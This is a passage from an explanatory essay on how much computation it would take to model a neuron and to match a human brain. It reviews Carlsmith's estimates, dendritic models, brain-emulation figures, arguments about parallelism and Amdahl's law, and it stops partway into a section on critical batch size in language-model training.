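A similar problem arises when researchers predict one neuron's activity from that of other neurons. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) discusses a recent analysis of recordings from mice, in which the separate influences of relatively few cells explained over 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's output. Dehghani argues that this result doesn't imply that neurons mostly just add up their inputs, and he constructs an artificial neuron to show why.

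Dehghani's neuron has two branches with three inputs each. It fires with probability 0.06 if neither branch has all three inputs active, 0.46 if one branch does, and 0.86 if both do. Each branch is therefore a strict coincidence detector. When Dehghani described the neuron by its six individual inputs, an additive model captured only 55% of the information that the inputs carried about the output. When he summarised the inputs with a single variable at the soma, an additive model captured 98.9% of the remaining information. The neuron was the same in both cases, but the summary had discarded most of the information about how inputs combine, so what remained looked simple.

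Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as when people take turns and how loudly they speak, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. Similarly, a model could predict much of a neuron's behavior without capturing what matters, and researchers can't check this without knowing the neuron's task.

### What the shape of a dendrite limits

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, gave Carlsmith a possible reason why dendrites might add little to the computation needed to model a neuron, even if they do matter. Dendrites form a tree whose branches join on the way to the soma and never form loops. If each non-linear step works on the sum of the inputs to one part of the tree, there can't be more such steps than inputs.

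Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for each addition and a generous 10 for each non-linear step. A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one non-linear step, or 1,010 FLOPs. Now suppose the inputs are divided among ten dendritic subunits:

- dendrites: 10 subunits × (100 additions + 10 for the non-linear step) = 1,100 FLOPs
- soma: 10 additions + 10 for the non-linear step = 20 FLOPs

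The model with dendritic subunits uses 1,120 FLOPs, 11% more than the point neuron, although it can compute functions that the point neuron can't. Each further subunit adds 11 FLOPs. With one subunit for every input, the dendrites add 11,000 FLOPs, about eleven times as many as the point neuron uses. That increase is large, but far smaller than the factor of a million between the convolutional network and a point neuron's firing rule.

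The argument depends on a tree structure in which each input goes to only one subunit. If each of the ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, the dendrites alone would need 10,000 additions. Anatomy makes this unlikely, but spikes that travel back from the soma into the dendrites can carry information between branches. Kim and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that their predictions of sodium spikes improved when they let subunits influence each other. Their main result weakens the argument only a little. In their account, each input affects the soma by two routes, so the model needs two trees side by side, and the subunits in one of them require more computation because they keep a changing state. But the total computation still grows in proportion to the number of subunits.

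A more serious problem is how often the model has to do the calculation. The example assumes the model processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If the inputs fire once a second on average, only about one spike arrives per millisecond, and an efficient program can skip the silent synapses. A point neuron then needs about 11 FLOPs per millisecond, one for the spike and 10 for the soma's non-linear step. If 100 subunits must still update every millisecond at 11 FLOPs each, the total rises to about 1,100 FLOPs, a hundred times as much. Carlsmith says the increase in this case could be 100 or 1,000 times. He adds that models of dendrites often use fewer subunits, and that a program may not have to update them at every step.

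Branch-ELM partly fits the argument. Its smallest successful version had 45 branches and added up the inputs within each, which suggests that most of the non-linear interaction in the simulated cell takes place between groups of synapses. But its hidden layer then combines every branch with every other, so the model stops following a tree at that point. It still needs little computation because it mixes 45 sums instead of 1,278 inputs.

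### Prediction and capability

Even if an accurate model of a neuron needed 2e10 FLOP/s, the neuron might not be able to do 2e10 FLOP/s of useful work. Carlsmith's counterexample is a hurricane. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane's path, but a hurricane can't sort a database or do anything else that a supercomputer does. The prediction takes a lot of computation because many interacting quantities affect the path. To use those interactions for computing, someone would have to be able to set the input, read the output, and change the process in between to suit the task.

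Unlike a hurricane, a neuron receives signals, sends signals and adjusts its synapses. But it can't adjust itself in all the ways that a network imitating it can. An engineer can train a network with 10 million parameters to do a huge variety of things besides imitating one pyramidal cell. The cell has thousands of synaptic weights and some ability to change its dendrites, so it may be able to compute only a small fraction of the functions that the network can.

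Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that a neuron can do more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, another adviser on his report, was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

In 2023, Spieler and colleagues trained ELM neurons not only to imitate a pyramidal cell but also to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes. The addition task took a more complex version of the model, with 186,000 parameters instead of 53,000. A larger ELM neuron could also usually detect whether a path connected two dots in an image that it received one pixel at a time, a task on which some much bigger networks failed. Spieler and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about biological neurons from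 these results, partly because they trained the models with a method that neurons probably don't use.

The amount of computation needed to imitate a neuron is still a useful upper limit on the amount needed to do its job. A program that reproduces everything about a neuron that affects other cells can do that job, even if a simpler program could do it another way. Carlsmith mentions a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions, in which complicated processes in the dendrites and soma seem to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A computer can do these directly. He also describes about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals that produce rhythms to control muscles. Quite different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm, so a model needn't copy any one combination exactly. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this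 circuit, told Carlsmith that the cells' biological details help it change smoothly between modes, which most models can't reproduce. A simplified model can therefore do part of a neuron's job well without doing all of it.

### Richer neurons or more of them?

Building networks from complex neurons is another way to find out what such neurons are good for. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, connected many ELM neurons and asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between adding neurons, making each neuron more complex, and giving each neuron more connections. They tested the networks on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text.

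Adding neurons improved performance, and so did making each neuron more complex, as long as the network's total size could grow. With the total size fixed, networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did best. When Spieler, Martius and Levina quadrupled the total size for the text task, the best design grew in both ways, from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

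They explain the compromise with a formula for the useful information in a layer of *N* neurons:

*I* = ½ Σ log₂(1 + *s*·*i*^(−*β*)), summed from *i* = 1 to *N*

The signal-to-noise ratio *s* measures how cleanly each neuron represents something relevant to the task, and it rises with the neuron's complexity up to a ceiling. The term *i*^(−*β*) makes each additional neuron contribute less, because the information in different neurons partly overlaps. If *P* is the total number of parameters and each neuron uses *k*ₑ for its internal workings and *k*꜀ for its connections, then the number of neurons is *N* = *P*/(*k*ₑ + *k*꜀). Making neurons more complex therefore increases *s* but reduces *N*. After fitting, the formula reproduced the general shape of the results, including the shift towards more neurons and more complex ones as *P* grew.

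The study tested only one family of artificial neurons. It also set the budget in parameters, while a brain is limited by energy and space, and an AI company by chips and time. Networks with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of time on a GPU. When Spieler, Martius and Levina measured the budget in FLOPs or running time, intermediate designs still did best, but the exact balance may depend on the hardware.

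Complexity inside a neuron can also partly replace well-organised wiring between neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) compared networks in which each neuron received neighbouring sound frequencies with networks in which each received random ones. The networks with organised wiring recognised spoken digits better, but their advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory units, and it disappeared with the largest number tested. The number of simple artificial units that equals one neuron therefore depends on the task, the wiring and how many neurons are already in the network.

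## How many operations per second would match a human brain?

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 1e12 to 1e43 operations per second. Part of the spread comes from gaps in neuroscience, including uncertainty about how much a single neuron computes. But people also mean different things by "matching" a brain, and the estimates furthest apart are mostly answers to different questions.

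### What counts as a match

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He defines a task as turning certain inputs into suitable outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The machine can use any method and need not be conscious.

A stricter question is how many FLOP/s a machine would need to perform the tasks in the way the brain does. A brain emulation would have to do this, because it is a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The number of FLOP/s needed depends on that level, and Carlsmith points out that it is hard to pick one that isn't arbitrary.

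The minimum is the fewest FLOP/s with which any possible program could do the brain's tasks, including programs that nobody may ever find.

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge is brick, counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it makes little sense without saying in what respect. Likewise, estimates from the brain can show that some number of FLOP/s is enough, but they are much weaker evidence of the minimum. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected the brain-based estimate to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain's methods for those tasks were nearly as efficient as possible and used most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

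### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else in the cell.

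Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the main calculation counts synaptic events:

- synapses in the brain: 1e14 to 1e15
- spikes arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
- synaptic events: 1e13 to 1e15 per second
- computation for each event: 1 to 100 FLOPs
- total: 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The figure of 1 FLOP comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

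The figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications. The channels that a spike opens at a synapse take time to close, so the spike's effect rises and fades gradually. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar, who in 2010 allowed 40 FLOPs for a 20-millisecond response. Two experts told Carlsmith that models could probably simplify this process or leave it out. Synapses also release neurotransmitter at random, but a computer can imitate simple randomness with little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

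The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. Exact counts of synapses and spikes would narrow that to a factor of 100. The remaining uncertainty is about how much detail of each event matters, which can't be determined by counting.

Other published figures for synapse counts and firing rates give a similar number of synaptic events. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2001 estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, and gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus. Together these imply about 8e13 to 7e14 synaptic events a second in the neocortex. The rates are mostly higher than Carlsmith's, but they often come from patients, and recordings tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. If the average across the brain were 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range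 would rise to 1e18. Many older estimates assumed 100 spikes a second, which he considers too high.

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 1e11 neurons again makes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every cell, but not for the 8,000-parameter network that Spieler and colleagues later fitted to a simulated pyramidal cell, which needs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s. If all 16 billion neurons in the cortex needed such a network and the rest of the brain needed little, the total would be about 2.6e17 FLOP/s, slightly above the range. If every neuron in the brain needed one, the total would be at least ten times the top of the range.

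The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't know what rules the brain uses. Carlsmith thought various models of learning would fit into the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He also assumed other kinds of signalling, such as neuromodulators and the activity of glia, would add little to the total. A chemical that spreads slowly through thousands of cells may have a large effect on behaviour, but a program doesn't have to update its concentration often.

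### Events or time steps

These figures assume that a synapse costs nothing while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations work differently and update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened there. With intervals of one millisecond, the count becomes:

- 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second

Updating every synapse once a millisecond takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at 1 FLOP per update, and 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s at 100 FLOPs per update. This is 1,000 times the event-based count if each synapse receives one spike a second, and 10,000 times if it receives one every ten seconds. Updating every tenth of a millisecond would take ten times more again.

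Some simulations combine the two approaches. Carlsmith describes one from 2009 that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. With 1e11 neurons and 1,000 steps a second, this requires 1e14 neuron updates a second, roughly as many as there are synaptic events. The computation needed to decide when neurons fire can therefore matter even though there are thousands of synapses for each neuron.

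The right count depends on what a synapse does between spikes. If its weight stays the same, updating it between spikes accomplishes nothing. If the effect of a spike lasts 20 milliseconds, as in Sarpeshkar's budget, a program has to follow it for only 20 one-millisecond steps. At one spike a second, that is 2% of all the steps. The full count would be necessary only if synapses keep changing without spikes, as they might in some forms of learning.

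The event-based count is therefore the more reasonable starting point for estimating how many FLOP/s are enough. It assumes that the computer can skip inactive synapses, which ordinary accelerators often can't do efficiently. Carlsmith treats this limitation as an engineering problem, not as a fact about how much computation the brain's tasks require. It still affects how many existing chips a brain-like program would occupy.

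### Emulating the brain in more and more detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain in time steps at different levels of detail. The table lists the levels that Carlsmith reports from their work, with the estimate for each and the number of B200 chips whose combined peak 8-bit speed would match it.

| What the emulation models | FLOP/s | B200 chips |
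|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e15 | Less than one |
| A network of spiking neurons | 1e18 | About 220 |
| The metabolome, or the chemicals of the cells' metabolism | 1e25 | About 2 billion |
| The states of protein complexes | 1e27 | About 220 billion |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 | About 2e27 |

These estimates seemed very rough to Carlsmith. He also noticed that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't match the method used for the rest of the table. With 1e15 synapses, 10 FLOPs per update and 1,000 steps a second, the figure should be 1e19 FLOPs per second.

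Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled attendees at a workshop on brain emulation about how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus seemed to lie between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which corresponds to 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Attendees at such a workshop are probably not typical of neuroscientists.

The same person can give very different figures without contradiction, because the requirement depends on how much detail is simulated. In 2012 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for detailed brain simulations, put the requirement for a very detailed model at 1e18 FLOP/s. In 2018 he put it at about 4e29 FLOP/s for a simulation of every molecule in real time.

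The higher rows show how much computation it takes to simulate a brain at a given level of detail, and nearly any object takes an enormous amount to simulate molecule by molecule. Jonas and Kording's transistor-level simulation of the 6502 microprocessor, for example, ran video games far more slowly than programs that reproduce only the chip's instructions. An estimate of 1e43 FLOP/s is therefore no reason to think that the brain's tasks need that much computation. It would become relevant if someone showed that the random movements of single molecules affect what people can do, and that no simpler model could reproduce the effect.

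### Dettmers's case for 1e21

In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that matching the brain's ordinary electrical and chemical signals alone would take about 1e21 FLOP/s, which is far above Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith includes this figure in a survey of earlier estimates.

Dettmers objected that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had simply multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rates, and had ignored new findings about dendrites. He instead treated each neuron as a small convolutional network whose filters cover the branches of the dendrites and five successive time steps. For granule cells, which are tiny and make up more than half of the brain's neurons, he used filters of 3 × 4 × 5, or 60 numbers. For Purkinje cells, which are much larger and receive the granule cells' signals, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 numbers. He considered the result a lower bound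 because it left out learning, glia and gene regulation.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a machine must perform a convolutional network's computations because a neuron resembles one. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate a single neuron leads to a similar total, 2e21 FLOP/s, but this is not independent support because both figures count the operations needed for convolution. Spieler and colleagues' network avoided convolution and needed much less computation. Dettmers also wrote that most neurons take in signals and fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, far more often than recordings and energy use suggest.

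He also had a more general argument that doesn't depend on convolution. The brain uses so much energy that natural selection strongly favored efficiency, and he thought it naive to expect engineers to manage with much less computation when they don't understand how the brain learns. Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution, which had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, within limits on volume, energy and genome size, and could never start over with a new design. The brain may be very efficient for something made under those conditions and still waste many operations by a computer's standards.

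### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure the computation the computer uses, and scale that up to the whole brain, without modelling neurons. Carlsmith (2020) calls this the functional method in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988. He started from the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the easiest parts of the nervous system to study, because researchers can control the light that enters and record the spikes that leave through the optic nerve. Moravec assumed the retina's function is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 1e9 calculations a second. He then multiplied by about 100,000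 to get 1e14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Both steps are doubtful. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different levels of light. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output have needed far more computation. Carlsmith estimates 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a full retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though he is very unsure and thinks the networks may use much more computation than necessary.

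The scaling factor is also uncertain, and could be anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one compares the retina with the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations a second for the brain, while scaling up the neural network figures gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Both calculations treat the brain as a very large retina, although the retina is more specialised and changes less with experience.

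Carlsmith tried the same method with the visual cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories. His middle estimate works as follows:

- computation: 1e9 FLOP per image × 10 images a second = 1e10 FLOP/s
- allowance for reaching human-level recognition: 1e10 × 100 = 1e12 FLOP/s
- share of the brain doing this work: 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain
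- total: 1e12 divided by that share = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s

The second and third lines are guesses, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so nobody knows how much of it a person uses to recognise a photograph. With other guesses, his results range from 1e13 to 3e17. He took this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low, since results far above 1e17 would require even more extreme assumptions than his.

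### Estimating from communication

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, based its estimate on how fast the brain moves information. It used a supercomputer benchmark that measures traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer searches a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. Machines that fetch scattered data quickly score higher, even if they are no better at arithmetic.

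If each synaptic event counts as following one link, the brain achieves about 2e13 to 6e14 TEPS. AI Impacts found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS across eight leading supercomputers. Applying that ratio to the brain gives about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

The calculation starts from the same quantity as the mechanistic method, the number of synaptic events, so it is less independent of that method than it looks. It differs mainly in assigning 500 to 600 FLOP/s to each event per second, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. The higher number reflects how engineers have chosen to balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers. There is no particular reason to expect the same balance in the brain, which might well have far more communication per calculation, since every neuron has thousands of connections.

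Christiano's rough comparison gives a lower estimate. He thought the brain's capacity for communication was about the same as, or worse than, that of a V100, an older Nvidia GPU. If the same is true of its capacity for computation, 1e14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail. The two differ by a factor of at least 100, which suggests that the method can't yet narrow the range.

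### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough for a machine to match the brain's performance, given suitable software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. He added that there is no consensus on the question among neuroscientists or anyone else.

These are Carlsmith's personal degrees of confidence. They allow a substantial chance, though less than one half, that the brain's tasks need more than 1e15 FLOP/s. A physical limit on how much computation 20 watts can power also gives some support to the upper figure, though he did not consider that limit conclusive.

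He found the reasons to go below the mechanistic range stronger than those to go above it. Neurons are noisy and often behave like their neighbours, so modelling each one separately may be unnecessary. The same kind of count can also overstate what a human-made computer can do, as it would if every transistor switch were counted as a FLOP.

This judgement warrants caution. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the more than 30 experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures. Experts' estimates also depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some assume that simple models are adequate until an experiment shows otherwise, while others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows it can be left out. Present experiments are too limited to change either group's view much.

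The tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's biological behaviour. A shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle. If biologists can't tell which details matter in the worm's 302 neurons, they can't be confident about which ones matter in the human brain's 86 billion.

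### Figures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still give figures thousands of times apart, and the ones near Carlsmith's estimate mostly reuse older work. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses 1e15 FLOP/s per brain to help estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050. He defers to Carlsmith for the figure, so his paper adds no evidence about the brain.

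In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) chooses 1e16 FLOP/s from a range of 1e15 to 1e17. He bases the range on Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) and on Levy and Calvert's 2021 paper about the energy the brain uses to compute. He calls the 1e16 figure a rough yardstick and warns that his results could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. That margin covers only his chosen range, while Sandberg and Bostrom's own estimates go far above 1e17 and Carlsmith's start at 1e13.

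*More than MACs* (2025) uses published measurements to estimate 7e13 to 7e14 synaptic operations a second, multiplying an average rate of 0.7 spikes a second by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. This necessarily falls inside Carlsmith's range for synaptic events, because the inputs are nearly the same. The paper counts each event as one operation, so its estimate doesn't help decide whether an event is worth 1 FLOP or 100.

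The highest recent figure, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, comes from Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They proposed that the brain's basic unit is a "neural sphere", a group of neurons whose cell bodies lie on the surface of a ball with their connections inside, because this arrangement saves energy. In simulations, some of these groups settled into long repeating patterns of spikes, which Ma and Guo interpret as memory, and others produced irregular activity, which they interpret as processing. They then designed a possible whole-brain architecture from such groups and calculated its capacity.

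The argument is new, but it doesn't rest on new measurements of the brain. The simulated groups had fewer than 1,000 neurons, and the most thorough analysis used only five, which Ma and Guo started in 221,551 different ways. Tests would still be needed to show whether real brains store and process information this way. Ma and Guo point out that their figure is within the physical limits on computing with 20 watts, but that shows only that the figure is physically possible.

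A paper's conclusion can depend on which estimate of the brain's FLOP/s it uses. Sharma calculates that if all the energy humanity uses went into computing, it could support 2e25 FLOP/s at a realistic efficiency for 2026. That equals 2 billion brains at 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, or 20,000 at 1e21, a figure Carlsmith thought unlikely but did not rule out.

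## Can a few fast processors do the work of billions of slow neurons?

Comparing a brain with a chip in operations per second assumes that the number of units doing the work doesn't matter. By this measure, a chip with 19,000 lanes is equal to 86 billion neurons if it performs as many useful operations each second. Many people doubt this assumption because the brain's power seems to come from its parallelism.

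### Parallelism as the brain's advantage

The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer design, compared brains with computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, a short book he left unfinished when he died and which was published in 1958. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarizes his comparison of about 10 billion neurons with roughly 10,000 active parts in a computer. He calculated that the vacuum tubes and transistors of his time worked 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, but that a neuron took up 100 million to a billion times less space than a machine part and used less energy by a similar factor. He concluded that a brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions a second as a machine of the same volume or power.

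Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain should do many things at once, while an efficient machine should do one thing at a time, or at most a few. This was a reasonable description of computers in 1958, but a B200 chip now completes more than 2 million operations each clock tick.

The neurobiologist Liqun Luo updated the argument in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He estimated that the brain can perform at most about 1,000 basic operations in sequence each second, because neither spikes nor synapses work faster than that. His figure for a personal computer was 10 billion. Yet a tennis player can track a serve of up to 160 miles an hour, move to the right spot and swing the racket within a few hundred milliseconds.

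Luo's explanation is massive parallelism. The eye's light-sensitive cells pass their signals to many kinds of neurons at the same time, and the retina extracts the ball's position, direction and speed within two or three synaptic connections. The motor cortex then sends commands to the legs, trunk and arms in parallel.

Parallelism can also make up for imprecise parts. Luo puts the precision of a single neuron's signal at about 1 part in 100. If another neuron averages *n* such independent signals, the error shrinks by a factor of √*n*, so 100 neurons together reach 1 part in 1,000. If the brain often works this way, it has less capacity than its number of neurons suggests, since a processor can get the same improvement by adding three or four bits to one number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, doubt that the brain has many duplicate neurons. They point out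 that in the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field. A small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person to part of the scene, which suggests that no spare neurons take over.

Luo's example shows why an animal with slow neurons needs so many of them working at once, but a machine with fast parts may not need as many.

### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Feldman and Ballard argued that neurons are too slow for the brain to do quick tasks in a long series of steps. A later paper, *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, restates the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, and at 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows only 100 steps. The brain's method of recognising a picture therefore can't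 have a serial depth (the number of steps that must follow one another) much above 100.

AI programs of the time ran millions of steps in sequence. Feldman and Ballard proposed modelling thought with large networks of simple units that all work at once.

The argument limits the number of steps the brain can take in sequence, but not the total amount of computation. At 1e14 synaptic events a second, the brain has time for 5e13 in half a second. The argument also applies only to quick responses, since a person who works on a problem for five minutes has time for 60,000 steps. And some steps may be much shorter than 5 milliseconds. Luo mentions that events within a dendrite, and signals sent through direct electrical connections between neurons, can in principle take less than a millisecond.

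The hundred-step argument is evidence against long serial programs, not against computers in general, as some people take it to be. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 has 152 layers, which is roughly the number of serial steps a brain can take according to the argument. If anything, needing so few serial steps makes the brain easier to imitate, because GPUs are best at calculations that involve a lot of work but few steps in sequence.

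### Time-sharing

One processor can simulate many neurons by time-sharing, which means updating them one at a time. It calculates the first neuron's new state, stores it, goes on to the second, and returns to the first when it has updated them all. As long as it calculates every new state from the other neurons' old states, the result is the same as if all the neurons had changed at once.

To find out whether time-sharing is fast enough, computer scientists look at a calculation's work, *W*, which is its total number of operations, and its depth, *D*. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions. Four processors can add four pairs at once, then two of them can add the results in pairs, and one can do the last addition. The work is 7 and the depth is 3. In general, *p* processors can finish a calculation in

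time ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*

where one unit of time is the time a processor takes for one operation. To see why, sort the operations into *D* layers, so that each layer uses only the results of earlier ones. A layer with *n* operations takes *n*/*p* units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one unit per layer, and so less than *D* in total.

The bound makes it possible to estimate how long a B200 would need to do one second of the brain's work, if the brain has 1e14 synaptic events a second and each takes one addition. The chip's rating of 4.5e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but the circuits perform them as a pair. A synaptic event needs only the addition, so the multiplication goes to waste:

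- work: 1e14 additions
- capacity: 4.5e15 / 2 = 2.25e15 additions per second
- time for the work: 1e14 / 2.25e15 ≈ 0.044 seconds

The depth adds almost nothing to the running time. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses, adding their inputs in pairs takes 14 layers, even when all of them are active. Deciding whether the neuron fires takes a few more, so the depth is about 20 per step. With steps of one millisecond, a full simulated second has a depth of 20,000. If each layer takes 10 ticks of the chip's clock, that is 200,000 ticks, or a ten-thousandth of a second. The synaptic events of a whole brain would therefore use about a twentieth of one chip's arithmetic capacity.

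This is the best case. The 8-bit figure applies to circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and synaptic events are too scattered to fill such blocks neatly. On the chip's ordinary lanes, which reach 7.5e13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, the same additions would take nearly three B200s. Carlsmith's upper allowance of 100 operations per event would multiply the work by 100, and the program must also work out when each neuron fires. Von Neumann noted that a machine doing parallel work in sequence also needs extra memory to store early results until the later ones are ready. The example leaves out the time it takes to move this data, which may be a tighter limit than the arithmetic.

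Still, none of these requirements depends on having one processor per neuron, so the brain's 86 billion neurons don't by themselves set a minimum number of processors. Someone who thinks existing chips fall short has to argue that each neuron does much more work than this example assumes, or that chips can't move the data fast enough.

### Spreading one task over more chips

Von Neumann also warned that a machine can't always replace a fast serial process with a slower parallel one, because some operations depend on the results of others.

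The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967, and the formula that expresses it is now called Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a task must run in sequence and *p* processors can divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*)

Suppose a task takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are strictly serial.

| Processors | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
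| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |

Using 10 processors instead of one saves 85.5 hours, but going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than an hour. No number of processors can bring the total below 5 hours.

Amdahl's law is less restrictive when the task can grow. In 1988 John Gustafson, who worked on parallel computers, observed that people with larger machines usually take on larger problems. If the parallel part grows and the serial part doesn't, the serial share shrinks and extra processors remain useful. AI companies do this when they use more chips to train larger networks or serve more customers. This approach doesn't help with a task of fixed size in which most steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a chatbot normally writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. More chips can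 produce more answers at once, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten the wait for a single long answer.

### How many examples can a training step use?

Training is also a chain of dependent steps. Each step changes the weights using an average over a batch of examples, and the next step has to start from the new weights. But chips can split a batch among them, so a larger batch lets more chips work at once.

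A larger batch also gives a more reliable average, which allows bigger changes to the weights and therefore fewer steps. But once the average is reliable enough, further examples mostly repeat what the others have already shown. The point at which this starts to matter is the critical batch size, a concept that *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) traces to McCandlish and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018. In their simplified model, a training run with batch size *B* needs

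steps = *S* · (1 + *B*꜀/*B*)

examples = *E* · (1 + *B*/*B*꜀)

where *B*꜀ is the critical batch size, *S* is the smallest possible number of steps, and *E* is the smallest possible number of examples. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum of both. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of examples. Ten times as many chips would thus cut the number of steps by only 45%, while the total computation would rise to 5.5 times as much.

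Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using two OLMo language models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They took saved versions from different points in training and continued training each with several batch sizes for another 2 billion tokens. They looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss, a measure of prediction error, no more than 0.01 above the loss with smaller batches.

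In both models, the critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model with small batches at first and enlarged them during training. It needed 43% fewer steps and finished with a slightly lower loss. They also found that the usual shortcut, which estimates the critical size from how much the best change to the weights varies between examples, gave estimates that were too low by several orders of magnitude.

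The critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024:

*B*꜀ = 22.91 × *D*^0.47

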